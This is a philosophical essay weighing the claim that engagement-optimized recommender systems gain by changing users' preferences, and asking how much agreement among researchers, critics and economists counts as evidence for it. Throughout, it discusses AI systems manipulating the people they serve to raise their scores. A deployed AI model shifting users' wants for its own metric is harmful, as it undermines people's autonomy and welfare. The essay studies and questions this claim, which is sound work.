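# Independent recognition of AI preference manipulation: how much it proves

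## The claim that a system serving people gains by changing them

An AI system manipulates preferences when it changes what people want because the change improves its score. Most writing on the subject concerns recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. AI safety researchers, critics of social media, philosophers and people who build recommender systems have all argued that a system rewarded for users' responses can gain by changing the users. Their agreement seems to be evidence that the problem is real, and the strength of that evidence depends partly on exactly what they agree about. The usual wording, "the algorithm manipulates you", covers several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

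### What a recommender system optimizes

A platform company may want advertising revenue, or contented users who come back next month. Neither goal helps its software decide which post to show a user first, because nobody can trace the effect of one such choice on next month's revenue. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that platforms use engagement as a stand-in. He defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent watching. This score is available almost immediately for every item in the feed. The system predicts it for each candidate item and, to a first approximation, sorts the feed by the prediction.

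Platforms rank content differently. According to the essay, Facebook combines likes, reactions, reshares and comments into a weighted average, while YouTube predicts how long the user will watch. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, but changed the target after clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous. These are only the primary objectives, and the companies add many other considerations. Still, each primary objective is based on what users do and doesn't account for how they came to want it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could therefore completely replace a user's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

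They write a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, an item as another list $x_t$ of the same length, and engagement as the product $u_t^T x_t$, which is large when the item fits the user's tastes. A system can raise that product by finding an $x_t$ that better fits the user's current tastes, or by moving $u_t$. Moving $u_t$ is a preference shift, which is a change in what the user wants rather than in what the user knows or sees. It can raise engagement because some tastes are easier to serve. There may be more content for them, or they may be stronger, and a user with a passion for one thing tends to engage more than a user with a mild interest in everything.

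Whether a system gains by changing its users also depends on how far ahead it optimizes. A *myopic* system picks the item with the best predicted immediate response. A long-horizon system picks the item with the largest predicted total response over many future items, so it chooses today's video partly for its effect on next week's clicks. Designers usually build such systems with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's choices to raise the sum of rewards over time. "Planning beyond the next click" means only this, and doesn't require the software to have a picture of the user's mind or anything like an intention. Carroll and colleagues call long-horizon optimization a growing trend in recommender design, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

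Myopic systems can change people too. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, by Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and other researchers at Facebook (2021), describes a feedback loop in which the system learns from a user's behavior, tailors what it offers, and then learns from how the user responds to the tailored offer. Such a loop might well narrow the user's tastes. But if the system chose every item only for the immediate response, the narrowing was a by-product of those choices and not a reason for them.

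### Russell's version and its four parts

The best-known statement of this worry comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that social media algorithms designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented, learn to modify the user's mind rather than simply show people things they like to click on: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He compares this to how any rational entity learns to modify its environment. People with extreme political views, he says, tend to be more predictable in what they click. Among the consequences, he lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

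Predictability alone doesn't get the system more clicks, since a user who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable. The argument works only if the system can reliably find something that predictable users will click. This makes it similar to the "easier to satisfy" version in Carroll and colleagues' paper, perhaps unsurprisingly, since Russell is one of its four authors.

Russell's passage also runs together four claims, and the rest of the argument is much easier to follow with names for them.

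The *incentive claim* is that changing the user would raise the system's score under its training objective. Several groups have examined this claim using formal models, which rely on assumptions about how users respond.

The *influence claim* is that the actions available to the system can change the user enough, and predictably enough, to matter. Whether this is true depends more on people than on software. In a World Economic Forum (2022) interview, Russell based his argument for it on repetition, saying that hundreds of nudges a day, kept up day after day, can shift a person's beliefs, preferences and opinions a long way. He may be right, but we can't infer from the number of nudges how far each one moves a person, and people can resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences.

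The *occurrence claim* is that deployed systems do change users in this way, and do so because it raises their score. Establishing this takes evidence such as experiments on real feeds, which no model can replace. The hardest part to check is whether the higher score is the reason for the change. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a United States Senate forum on AI, treats the matter as settled, writing that recommender systems pursuing clicks or engagement "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies".

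The *generality claim* is that the same thing holds across designs, objectives and settings, not just for one kind of social media feed. Russell plainly believes this too. He presents the social media case as an example of what goes wrong whenever people give a machine the wrong fixed objective, calls it "just a foretaste", and invites the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

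Together the four make up the preference-manipulation claim that a system optimized on users' responses will tend to change the users so that it scores better. People who seem to agree about the claim often share only one of its parts. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2021) quotes Russell's passage and agrees that a sufficiently sophisticated system can and must behave this way in principle, but he is surprised by the suggestion that it is happening now. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, asserted the incentive claim for long-horizon systems in 2022, but added that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The Senate statement, a year and a half later, omits this reservation and cites no measurement to support the point. Counting both as support for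 "the claim" would count Russell twice, for two positions that differ in strength.

### A worked example

A toy case with invented numbers shows how the incentive depends on the other quantities. A user with mixed tastes clicks on items matching those tastes with probability 0.5, and on sensational items with probability only 0.3. But each sensational item the user sees has a 0.5 chance of converting them, and a converted user clicks on sensational items with probability 0.8.

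Serving the existing taste for $N$ steps earns $0.5N$ expected clicks. If $p$ is the chance of conversion at each showing, then always showing sensational items earns

$$0.8N - \frac{0.5}{p}\left(1-(1-p)^N\right).$$

The term $0.8N$ is the number of clicks a user who was a fan from the start would make. The rest is the number of clicks lost before the user becomes a fan.

| Steps | Serve existing taste | Always sensational, conversion 0.5 | Always sensational, conversion 0.01 |
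|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| 114 | 57.0 | 90.2 | 57.1 |

Over two steps, steering earns fewer clicks than not steering, 0.85 against 1.0, because the system gives up clicks at first and has too little time to earn them back. Steering wins from three steps on, and over ten steps it earns about 7.0 clicks against 5.0. If the chance of conversion is 0.01, ten steps of steering earn only 3.2 clicks, and always steering comes out ahead only from about 114 steps. For a system that could tell whether the user had converted yet, steering would be worthwhile over a somewhat shorter period. Each attempt loses 0.2 clicks and has a 0.01 chance of adding 0.3 clicks to every later step, so an attempt is worthwhile if 67 or more steps remain after it. That lowers the threshold to 68 steps, which is still a long time to keep offering a user things they mostly don't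 want.

The incentive depends on both a long enough horizon and enough influence, so the objective alone can't establish it. "Maximize clicks" gives a system no reason to steer this user if only the next click counts, since 0.3 is less than 0.5. Russell's passage doesn't specify a horizon. Because the incentive also depends on influence, the incentive and influence claims are not fully separate. Someone who thinks people are very hard to change should doubt both that recommender systems succeed in changing them and that the systems would gain by trying, at least over any horizon that engineers actually use. Freitas-Groff raised a similar doubt. He expected any gain from making people more predictable to be hidden by noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already want to click.

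If the unconverted user instead clicks on sensational items with probability 0.6 rather than 0.3, a myopic system will show those items from the first step, because 0.6 is higher than 0.5, and the user will convert just as surely as before. An outside observer would see a recommender pushing sensational material and a user acquiring a taste for it, exactly as in the long-horizon case. The influence claim is true of this user, but the system would have made the same choices if conversion had been impossible, so the gain from changing the user does not explain its behavior. Evidence that people's tastes changed after months on a platform therefore does not establish the occurrence claim, unless there is also evidence that the change was why the system favored those items.

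### What the claim is easily mistaken for

Many people regret the time they spend on social media, but their regret doesn't show that the platform has changed them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers an explanation that involves no change in preferences. It compares the user to a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips without really wanting to. The host sees the empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills it. The host means well but makes matters worse by mistaking behavior for preference.

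In the model, the user has two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive, and "system 2" is forward-looking and represents what the user actually wants. After each item there is a probability $p$ that system 1 reacts and the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. At some random point system 2 stops getting value from the session, but the user can leave only when system 1 does not react. After that point the user still consumes $p/(1-p)$ more items on average, which is one more if $p$ is 0.5 and nine more if $p$ is 0.9. Each of these items leaves the user worse off, because the user could have been doing something else. A platform that measures session length sees engagement grow and infers that users are happier. If it keeps moving towards content with a higher $p$, engagement rises steadily until system 2 decides that visits are no longer worthwhile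 and the user quits altogether.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform is trying to maximize users' welfare. They argue that it misreads users whose preferences are inconsistent but fixed. A better model of what users want would fix this problem, but a better model of users might make a system that shifts preferences more effective. Because misreading preferences is different from changing them, a user who feels hooked, or a designer who says that engagement is a bad measure of welfare, is not yet reporting that anyone's wants have changed.

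New information can lead a user to click on the same things as a new desire would. Freitas-Groff gives the example of a YouTube channel that a user has never come across. After seeing one video, the user may click on the follow-ups, so an algorithm has an incentive to introduce people to channels that lead to a lot of further watching. But the user may have wanted that sort of video all along. Freitas-Groff argues that a change counts as a preference shift only if what people want changes while the rest of their environment, including their information, stays the same. One rough test is whether the user would have watched the channel earlier had they known about it. If so, only their knowledge has changed.

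The test works better for channels than for politics, where a new opinion usually brings both new beliefs and new loyalties. The literature does not distinguish the two very carefully. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, define a preference as a mental process, conscious or not, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking something. They admit that researchers also use the word for beliefs and knowledge, and that discussions of preference manipulation often concern the manipulation of beliefs. Two authors who warn of "changing preferences" may therefore mean different things.

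Capturing someone's attention is different again. *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary, warned that social media companies sell attention to advertisers and put enormous effort into extracting more of it. In *But what kinds of puppets are we?* (2020), the AI researcher Katja Grace asked what kind of distortion this effort would produce. If the resources go into keeping you scrolling, you may look at your phone too much, but there is no clear pressure on your opinions or conduct except towards the phone. She calls this "distorted-looking". If the resources go into making you do what an advertiser wants, you may end up with whatever opinions and actions somebody paid the most for. She calls this "distorted-acting". The film gave her the impression of distorted-acting, but on reflection she thought the business was mostly distorted-looking, with advertisers then persuading people as they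 always have. Getting people to click on advertisements falls somewhere between the two.

Grace didn't think the line was sharp, and her reason leads back to Russell's worry. You are likely to look more if you become interested in a subject with a great deal of content, or in something that upsets you and holds your attention, so a system scored only on how much you look could gain by changing your interests. 80,000 Hours' *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media*, the page for a podcast interview with one of the film's main voices, attributes roughly this claim to the film, that the algorithms try to shift what you believe and enjoy so that they can more easily predict which recommendations will keep you there. Grace even wondered whether changing opinions as a side effect might be worse than changing them for a buyer, because a buyer at least wants people to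 hold the opinion, while an opinion that arose because it kept people scrolling could be anything.

Distorting people's viewing can thus shift their preferences, but it doesn't prove that their preferences have shifted. A platform might take three hours a day from someone without changing their politics, tastes or plans. Critics who object to the lost time have a serious complaint, which would stand even if the platform influenced nothing except the habit of picking up the phone.

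### When a preference shift is a harm

A preference shift need not be bad for anyone, even if a system caused it. People often pick up new tastes from recommendations, and many are glad of it. Ashton and Franklin argue that welcome shifts can be told apart from manipulative ones by the user's *meta-preferences*, meaning preferences about one's own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would rather like them, for fear of missing out on a whole cuisine. A recommender that brought this about would benefit its user. But if someone enjoys a certain film and wishes they didn't, a system that strengthened the taste would go against that wish.

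Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as a deliberate change to someone's preferences that an outside party makes without the person's permission and that harms their autonomy. They add that it can succeed even on people who know about it and understand how it works. The word "deliberate" fits a person better than a ranking algorithm. The preference-manipulation claim requires only that the change raises the system's score and that training favors it for that reason, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

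Other researchers compare preference shifts with a baseline to separate acceptable shifts from suspect ones. Carroll and colleagues ask how a user's preferences would have shifted under random recommendations, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender system, and flag large departures for investigation. They concede that the method will penalize some harmless systems. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on the total size and speed of the shift relative to a baseline. It treats preference change as natural and focuses on large or rapid changes driven mainly by the system, especially when they leave the person worse off. Ashton and Franklin find the random baseline unsatisfactory because a user may want a shift that a random feed would never produce. They acknowledge that their own criterion also has a gap, since a recommender system could change the user's meta-preferences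 first, and the user would then approve of the other changes.

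## When agreement between separate groups is evidence

A reader who can't check the preference-manipulation claim directly can still notice that people with very different training make it. *Convergence* means that separate groups reach the same claim. It can be good evidence, and people often trust a diagnosis more when a second doctor agrees with it. But it can be worthless, as when the second doctor has only read the first one's notes.

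### The argument and its premises

An argument from convergence has four premises: the groups assert the same claim, they reached it separately, they are more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false, and no *common cause* explains their agreement equally well. A common cause is something other than the truth of the claim that leads several groups to assert it.

Whether two groups make the same claim depends on how finely one divides it. If one group asserts all four parts of the preference-manipulation claim and another asserts only the incentive claim, they agree only about the incentive, even if both write that "algorithms manipulate us".

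Agreement on a detailed claim is stronger evidence than agreement on a general one. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, discusses ten witnesses who all report the same taxi license number, a string of six random letters and digits. There are about 2.2 billion such numbers, so even very poor witnesses would hardly ever agree by guessing. Whether platforms manipulate their users is closer to a yes-or-no question, so several people could easily guess the same answer. If separate groups agreed on which users change, in what direction and how fast, guessing would be a much worse explanation. But a common cause might still explain the agreement well. Hudson adds that the driver may have fitted a trick plate, in which case all ten witnesses would report the same wrong number.

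The groups must also have some ability to tell whether the claim is true. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a group would have warned of manipulation whatever it found, its warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind.

Reaching a claim separately is harder to define. The argument needs *conditional independence*, which means that if the claim is true, one group's accepting it makes another's accepting it no more likely, and the same holds if the claim is false. When we don't know whether the claim is true, learning that one group accepts it should still make us expect the same from another, provided both are any good at detecting the truth. Groups that have never met can fail to be conditionally independent, because they may have read the same book.

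### What three agreeing groups are worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence $E$ on a claim $H$. In its odds form it is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}.$$

The left side is the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) shows that the likelihood ratios of separate groups multiply under conditional independence.

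In an invented example, a claim starts with a probability of 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. Three groups examine it and all assert it. Each had a probability of 0.8 of asserting it if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, so one group's assertion has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If the groups are independent, the combined ratio is the cube of this, about 19, and the probability of the claim rises to 0.86. If all three are repeating one source, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that source alone. The ratio is then 2.7 and the probability rises only to 0.47, so the claim is still more likely false than true.

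Usually nobody knows for certain which of these cases applies, so each likelihood has to be an average over both. With an even chance that all three groups drew on one source, the probability that they agree is 0.656 if the claim is true and about 0.164 if it is false.

| Chance that one source lies behind all three | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.77 |
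| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.47 |

If there is an even chance that the three groups share a common source, the ratio falls from 19 to 4.0, close to the 2.7 it would be if they certainly shared one. Even a one-in-ten chance cuts the ratio almost in half. Three independent groups would all assert a false claim with a probability of only 0.027, whereas three groups repeating one source would do so whenever the source did, with probability 0.3. So if there is an even chance of a common source and the groups agree on a false claim, a common source is nearly always the reason. Anyone who wants to use convergence as strong evidence must therefore be very confident that the groups are independent, not just think it more likely than not.

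Agreement is a reason to suspect copying. In the even-chance case, learning that all three groups agree raises the probability of a common source from 0.5 to 0.74. If ten groups all agree, the likelihood ratio is about 3.0, lower than for three, and the probability of the claim falls to 0.50. Ten independent groups would all assert a true claim only about 11 percent of the time, so unanimity among ten points much more strongly to a common source than to independence. A few dissenters would make independence more likely, though they would also count against the claim. Hudson cites a related finding from Dietrich and Spiekermann's work on group decisions that when voters share misleading influences, a large group can be less reliable than one person.

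### How different methods can share a mistake

Stegenga and Menon call lines of evidence *ontically independent* when they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. They argue that this doesn't ensure probabilistic independence, which is what permits multiplication. People often judge groups' independence by how different they look in these respects, so a philosopher and an engineer seem more independent than two engineers.

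Sometimes methods only appear to differ. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, after preserving the bacteria in several ways, and apparently in living cells too. Other researchers purified mesosomes and tested them in several species. Most biologists now think mesosomes were an artifact, since the apparently diverse observations relied on a shared sample-preparation technique.

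A shared weak point doesn't make the conclusion false, either. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA carried inherited traits from one strain of bacteria to another, including the substance's chemical composition, its molecular weight and how enzymes affected it. Critics replied that all six tests used the same purified extract, and that the chemical tests of the time would have missed as much as 5 percent protein in it. This was a good objection to counting the evidence six times, but the conclusion was correct.

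Two results can each support a hypothesis but together count against it, even when the methods behind them have nothing in common. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective with a list of suspects, half of whom come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and type A blood. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60 percent are blond, against 40 percent of the others, so the hair alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6. The percentages for type A blood are the same, so the blood alone also raises it to 0.6. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both blond hair and type A blood, compared with 40 percent of the others. Together the two clues therefore lower the probability to one third, although the laboratory tests for hair and blood are unrelated.

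Reports about recommender systems could conflict in the same way. One group might find that a feed makes its users obsessed with politics, while another finds that it makes the same users lose interest in politics. Either report alone would support the claim that the feed changes people, but together they suggest that at least one group measured badly. A survey that only counted the groups worried about preference shifts would still count both as support.

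Separate groups can safely share some assumptions. Stegenga and Menon point out that two instruments can both depend on wave optics without much risk, because the theory is so well established. Shared assumptions are a problem when they may well be wrong. By the same reasoning, it hardly matters that everyone who models recommender systems uses ordinary probability theory, but it would matter a lot if they all assumed that people come to like whatever they see often.

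Independence also depends on the claim. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, argue that methods need to have separate sources of error, and give the example of two brain imaging methods, one that tracks oxygen in the blood and one that tracks tiny electrical currents. The methods are fairly independent as measures of which area is active, but not as measures of what the person is thinking, because both then depend on the same hypotheses about which area does what. Similarly, two groups might derive the incentive claim separately but rely on the same news stories for the occurrence claim. Their agreement would then be stronger evidence for the incentive claim than for the occurrence claim.

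### Whether diversity helps at all

Hudson goes much further and denies that reaching one result by several diverse methods has any advantage. One of his arguments is that conditional independence is too easy to get. Given that a claim is true, he says, the result of rerunning an experiment an hour later is independent of the first result. It would follow that a scientist could raise the probability of the claim to its limit by repeating a barely reliable procedure with trivial changes, and nobody thinks scientific support is that easy to get.

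This works against a version of the argument that requires independence only when the claim is true. The full argument also requires independence when the claim is false, and repeating an experiment doesn't meet that condition, because an instrument with a hidden fault that gives a wrong reading at noon will probably give another at one. Hudson diagnoses the problem as a failure to account for common causes. That is a reason to look for common causes, but I don't think it shows that diverse methods have no special value.

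His other main example is harder to dismiss. He imagines interviewing three people in the sixteenth century who believe that the sun goes around the earth. One trusts the Catholic Church, another has read Copernicus and finds his arguments unconvincing, and the third has read Ptolemy and finds him persuasive. They have different reasons, and they agree on something false. Kuorikoski and Marchionni's general answer to such cases is that using several methods was never supposed to guarantee the truth, only to make inferences from imperfect methods more reliable. That seems right, but an observer at the time could easily have overrated the agreement, because the three people reached it in such different ways. All three saw a sky in which the sun appears to move, and checking who had talked to whom would not have revealed this shared source of error.

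Hudson would rather use diverse methods to learn different things and then see whether the results fit together, which he calls a coherence argument. Galileo's telescope, for example, undermined the earth-centered view by revealing two things that didn't fit it, the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter. The approach suits the preference-manipulation claim quite well because the claim's parts call for different evidence. But results that fit together don't confirm each other as repeated findings would. If three parts of the claim were independent and each had a probability of 0.8, the probability that all three were true would be only 0.51.

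### Ruling out rivals

The study of Brownian motion shows what a further line of evidence should do. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected something peculiar to that plant, but pollen from other plants jiggled too. To test whether the cause was a vital force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. By the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that the motion came from the liquid itself, in line with Einstein's explanation that its molecules were knocking the particles about.

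These experiments were fairly similar. Many changed only one feature, so they shared most of their possible errors. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that they were still diverse in the way that matters. On his account, a new line of evidence counts when it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier evidence left open. The favored explanation must lead us to expect the new result, and the rival must lead us to expect its absence. For example, the movement of minerals counts because we would expect it if molecules cause the motion, but not if a vital force does.

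Ruling out a rival explanation strengthens the favored one more when the rival was more probable to begin with. Suppose the evidence so far gives the favored explanation a probability of 0.5, a rival 0.3, and everything else 0.2. A new result then rules out the rival but was certain under all the remaining explanations. The probability of the favored explanation rises to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. If the rival had started at 0.02, ruling it out would have raised that probability only to 0.51. An elaborate test of an explanation that nobody found plausible therefore adds very little support, however unusual its method.

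Rival explanations for agreement about preference manipulation include a shared analogy, shared politics and a common misreading of the same facts. Another warning from someone with the same politics as the earlier critics doesn't weaken the political explanation. A warning from someone whose politics would incline them to defend the platforms counts against that explanation, even if that person has the same training as the critics and uses the same data. But it doesn't make it any less likely that the data are misleading.

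Schupbach presents his account as a replacement for those based on independence, partly because Brown's experiments fail every test of independence he considers. Stegenga and Menon reply that conditional independence is sufficient but not necessary. If it holds, further supporting evidence is guaranteed to help, though modestly, but they concede that scientists can seldom be sure it holds. The two accounts seem to me useful in different situations. Multiplying likelihood ratios is the right way to combine evidence from groups known to be independent. When their independence is in doubt, as it nearly always is with public warnings, it is more useful to ask which rival explanation each new group rules out.

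### When models agree

Much of the case for the incentive claim comes from mathematical models rather than observations, and philosophers disagree about whether agreement among models confirms anything. In 1966, the population biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument that it does. Every model of a natural system contains false simplifications, so a result might depend on one of them. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify differently but share a central biological assumption. If they all give similar results, the results probably don't depend on the simplifications. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) describes Levins's line "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" as a kind of shibboleth for believers in the method.

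The standard example concerns predators and prey. In a simple model, a poison that kills both species leaves more prey and fewer predators than before. The same result appears in models where the prey can hide or the predators can get full. Philosophers call such a result *robust*, which here means that it still holds when the assumptions, methods or systems used to test it change.

Orzack and Sober objected in 1993 that models built around a common assumption are not independent. This is true in the everyday sense of "independent", since finding a result in one such model makes it more likely in the next. But models, like human witnesses, don't have to be completely uncorrelated for their agreement to count as evidence. A more serious objection, which Dethier's *The Unity of Robustness* attributes to Orzack and Sober among others, is that models are theoretical constructions, not observations.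 Agreement among them may therefore be evidence only about the models themselves.

Dethier replies that scientists treat the output of models as evidence all the time, for example when they use a model of the solar system to date an ancient eclipse. And if one output can be evidence, the ordinary rules of probability apply to two. For any two pieces of evidence,

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid \neg H)}=\frac{S(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{S(E_1,E_2\mid \neg H)}\times L_1\times L_2,$$

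where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are their separate likelihood ratios. $S$ is the probability of getting both pieces of evidence divided by the product of their separate probabilities, all calculated on the assumption after the bar. It equals 1 if the two are independent on that assumption and exceeds 1 if they tend to occur together. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the evidence came from a model, an experiment or a witness.

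The formula also shows how much copying weakens the evidence. If two of the groups from the earlier example repeat one source, $S$ is 0.8/0.64, or 1.25, when the claim is true and 0.3/0.09, or about 3.3, when it is false. Dividing the first value by the second gives 0.375. Multiplying the combined ratio of 7.1 by 0.375 reduces it to 2.7, the ratio for the source alone.

Harris doubts that models resemble instruments enough for the usual argument to apply. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, you should believe them, because your weight causes each reading and would explain why they match. But the truth of a model's conclusion doesn't cause the model to produce it. Agreement among several models with different false assumptions may be a coincidence even when the conclusion is true, unless we have another reason to think the models track the part of the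 world they describe.

Dethier convinces me that agreement among models *can* confirm a claim about the world, but I also agree with Harris that this depends on a connection between the models and the world, which agreement alone doesn't provide. In the toy recommender from the previous section, whether steering was worthwhile depended partly on how easily users convert. Steering might turn out to be worthwhile in ten models with different learning algorithms and different kinds of content. That would be good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of algorithm. But if all ten were built on the assumption that users convert easily, their agreement would not be evidence about whether real users do.

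Harris returned to the subject in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025), which argues that Schupbach's account can't explain why agreement should matter among models that make incompatible assumptions about the same system. It compares such models to people questioned about a murder. In Room A, exactly one person saw the crime, and the rest can only guess or lie. If all of them independently name the same suspect, the investigator has learned a lot, because the one real witness must be among them. But the explanation can't be that they all saw it, since only one did. In Room B, either everybody saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so the answers after the first add nothing.

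Schupbach's method needs both a favored explanation on which every speaker is reliable and a rival that predicts disagreement. Room A excludes the favored explanation and Room B excludes the rival. Harris concludes that an investigator who doesn't know which room it is can't use the method either. That conclusion seems too hasty to me. The investigator can give some probability to "this is Room B and they all saw it" and some to "this is Room A and the first speaker was guessing", and a second speaker naming the same suspect would fit the first possibility much better than the second. Room A still shows that agreement can be valuable when most of those who agree know nothing, provided that they don't copy each other and at least one of them is in a position to know. With models, as Harris says, the difficulty is knowing whether the collection includes an adequate one.

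### Discoveries made more than once

Separate people often reach the same idea. The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that such "multiples" are the normal pattern in science. Once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on a problem, several of them are likely to solve it at about the same time. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and each credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population with helping him see it.

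Separate groups can arrive at the same idea at the same time even if it is false. People with the same tools who ask the same question will often give the same answer, and the tools can produce shared mistakes as readily as shared discoveries. In the 1770s, Joseph Priestley and Carl Wilhelm Scheele separately isolated oxygen. Both explained it in terms of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off and that doesn't exist. Their agreement about the gas was good evidence because each had made it and watched how things burned in it, but their agreement about phlogiston came from the chemistry they had both learned.

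In both agreements, each man could truthfully say that he had reached his conclusion without the other, but the agreements differ in how much the experiments had to do with the conclusion. So when two groups report that recommender systems gain by changing their users, it matters whether each group did anything that could have turned out differently. If both applied the standard theory of reward-maximizing agents to a feed, their conclusion may be valid, but they were likely to reach the same one whatever real platforms do. In that case, whether the groups were in contact matters less than the theory they started from.

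### The groups that saw no problem

The calculation with three groups assumed that no other groups had examined the question. Surveys of agreement tend to count the groups that assert a claim and leave out those that looked and saw no problem. Counting those groups as well can change the result completely.

In the example, a group that looks and doesn't assert the claim is evidence against it. A group does this with probability 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 0.29. Adding one such group to the three that agreed lowers the probability of the claim from 0.86 to 0.64. Adding two lowers it to 0.34, and adding three lowers it to 0.13, which is below the initial 0.25. These figures assume that the groups are independent.

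More often, a reader hears only from the groups that gave a warning and doesn't know how many others examined the claim. Suppose that 20 independent groups examined it and the reader learns only that at least three asserted it. Even if the claim were false, this would happen with a probability of about 0.96. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.04, so three warnings that seemed to be strong evidence barely raise the probability of the claim above 0.25.

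Silence is hard to interpret. A group that never considered the question counts as neither agreeing nor disagreeing, and most people who work on recommender systems may never have considered it. Those who looked and found nothing have little reason to write about it. Freitas-Groff published his doubts about the occurrence claim, but a team that briefly considers the idea and drops it leaves no record. Supporting evidence can also go unreported, since a company that found its feed changing users' preferences might prefer not to announce it.

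Searching for more people who have warned about manipulation can't fix this, because the search would still miss those who haven't. A better method would be to start from a list drawn up for another purpose, such as the speakers at a recommender-systems conference in a given year, and ask the people on it whether they had examined the question and what they concluded.

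## Who reached the claim, and how separate they were

No survey of recommender engineers on preference manipulation seems to exist, so a count has to start from the people who published a warning. Their warnings are enough to check two premises of the argument from convergence, namely that the groups made the same claim and that they reached it separately. The first of these people to publish was writing about advertising.

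### Sellers who create wants

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production in rich countries increasingly creates the wants it then satisfies. He called this the *dependence effect*. Producers create wants directly, through advertising and salesmanship, and indirectly, because people come to want what their neighbors have. Galbraith was attacking a familiar defense of economic growth, that more output must be good because people want more goods. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Finding him these goods would be a sensible way to help, unless he had cultivated the demons himself and the search stirred them up.

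Galbraith asserted something like all four parts of the preference-manipulation claim, but about firms. He argued that a firm earns more if people want its product, that advertising can make them want it, that firms advertise for that reason, and that the pattern holds across affluent economies. His advertisers already know what they want people to buy, and his account includes no system that discovers for itself which changes in people benefit it.

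Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He conceded that people learn nearly all their wants, beyond food, shelter and sex, from those around them, but he denied that this makes the wants unimportant. Nobody is born wanting to read novels, and novelists have done much to create the taste, yet few people would call literature worthless for that reason. Hayek also denied that any one producer can determine what particular consumers want, since each producer is only one of many competing influences on them.

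Hayek's second objection, to the influence claim, was stronger in 1961 than it is now. An advertiser then bought the same page for every reader and could seldom tell which readers the ad had influenced. A feed chooses items for each person and records the response within seconds. But its users also have friends, jobs and other feeds, so Hayek's doubt still applies, though less strongly.

### Critics of social media

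Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, published the essay *Agents of Alienation* in 1995, when companies were promising "intelligent agents" that would pick out news and products for their owners. He expected such an agent to have a crude model of its owner's interests, and expected owners to simplify themselves until the model fitted. This is an early influence claim without an incentive claim, since owners could change in this way even if the agent weren't maximizing anything.

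In *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018), Lanier came much closer to Russell. He described platforms that constantly adjust what each person sees based on how that person reacts, and that rent the resulting power over behavior to customers. By then he was also asserting an incentive, but he attributed it mainly to a business.

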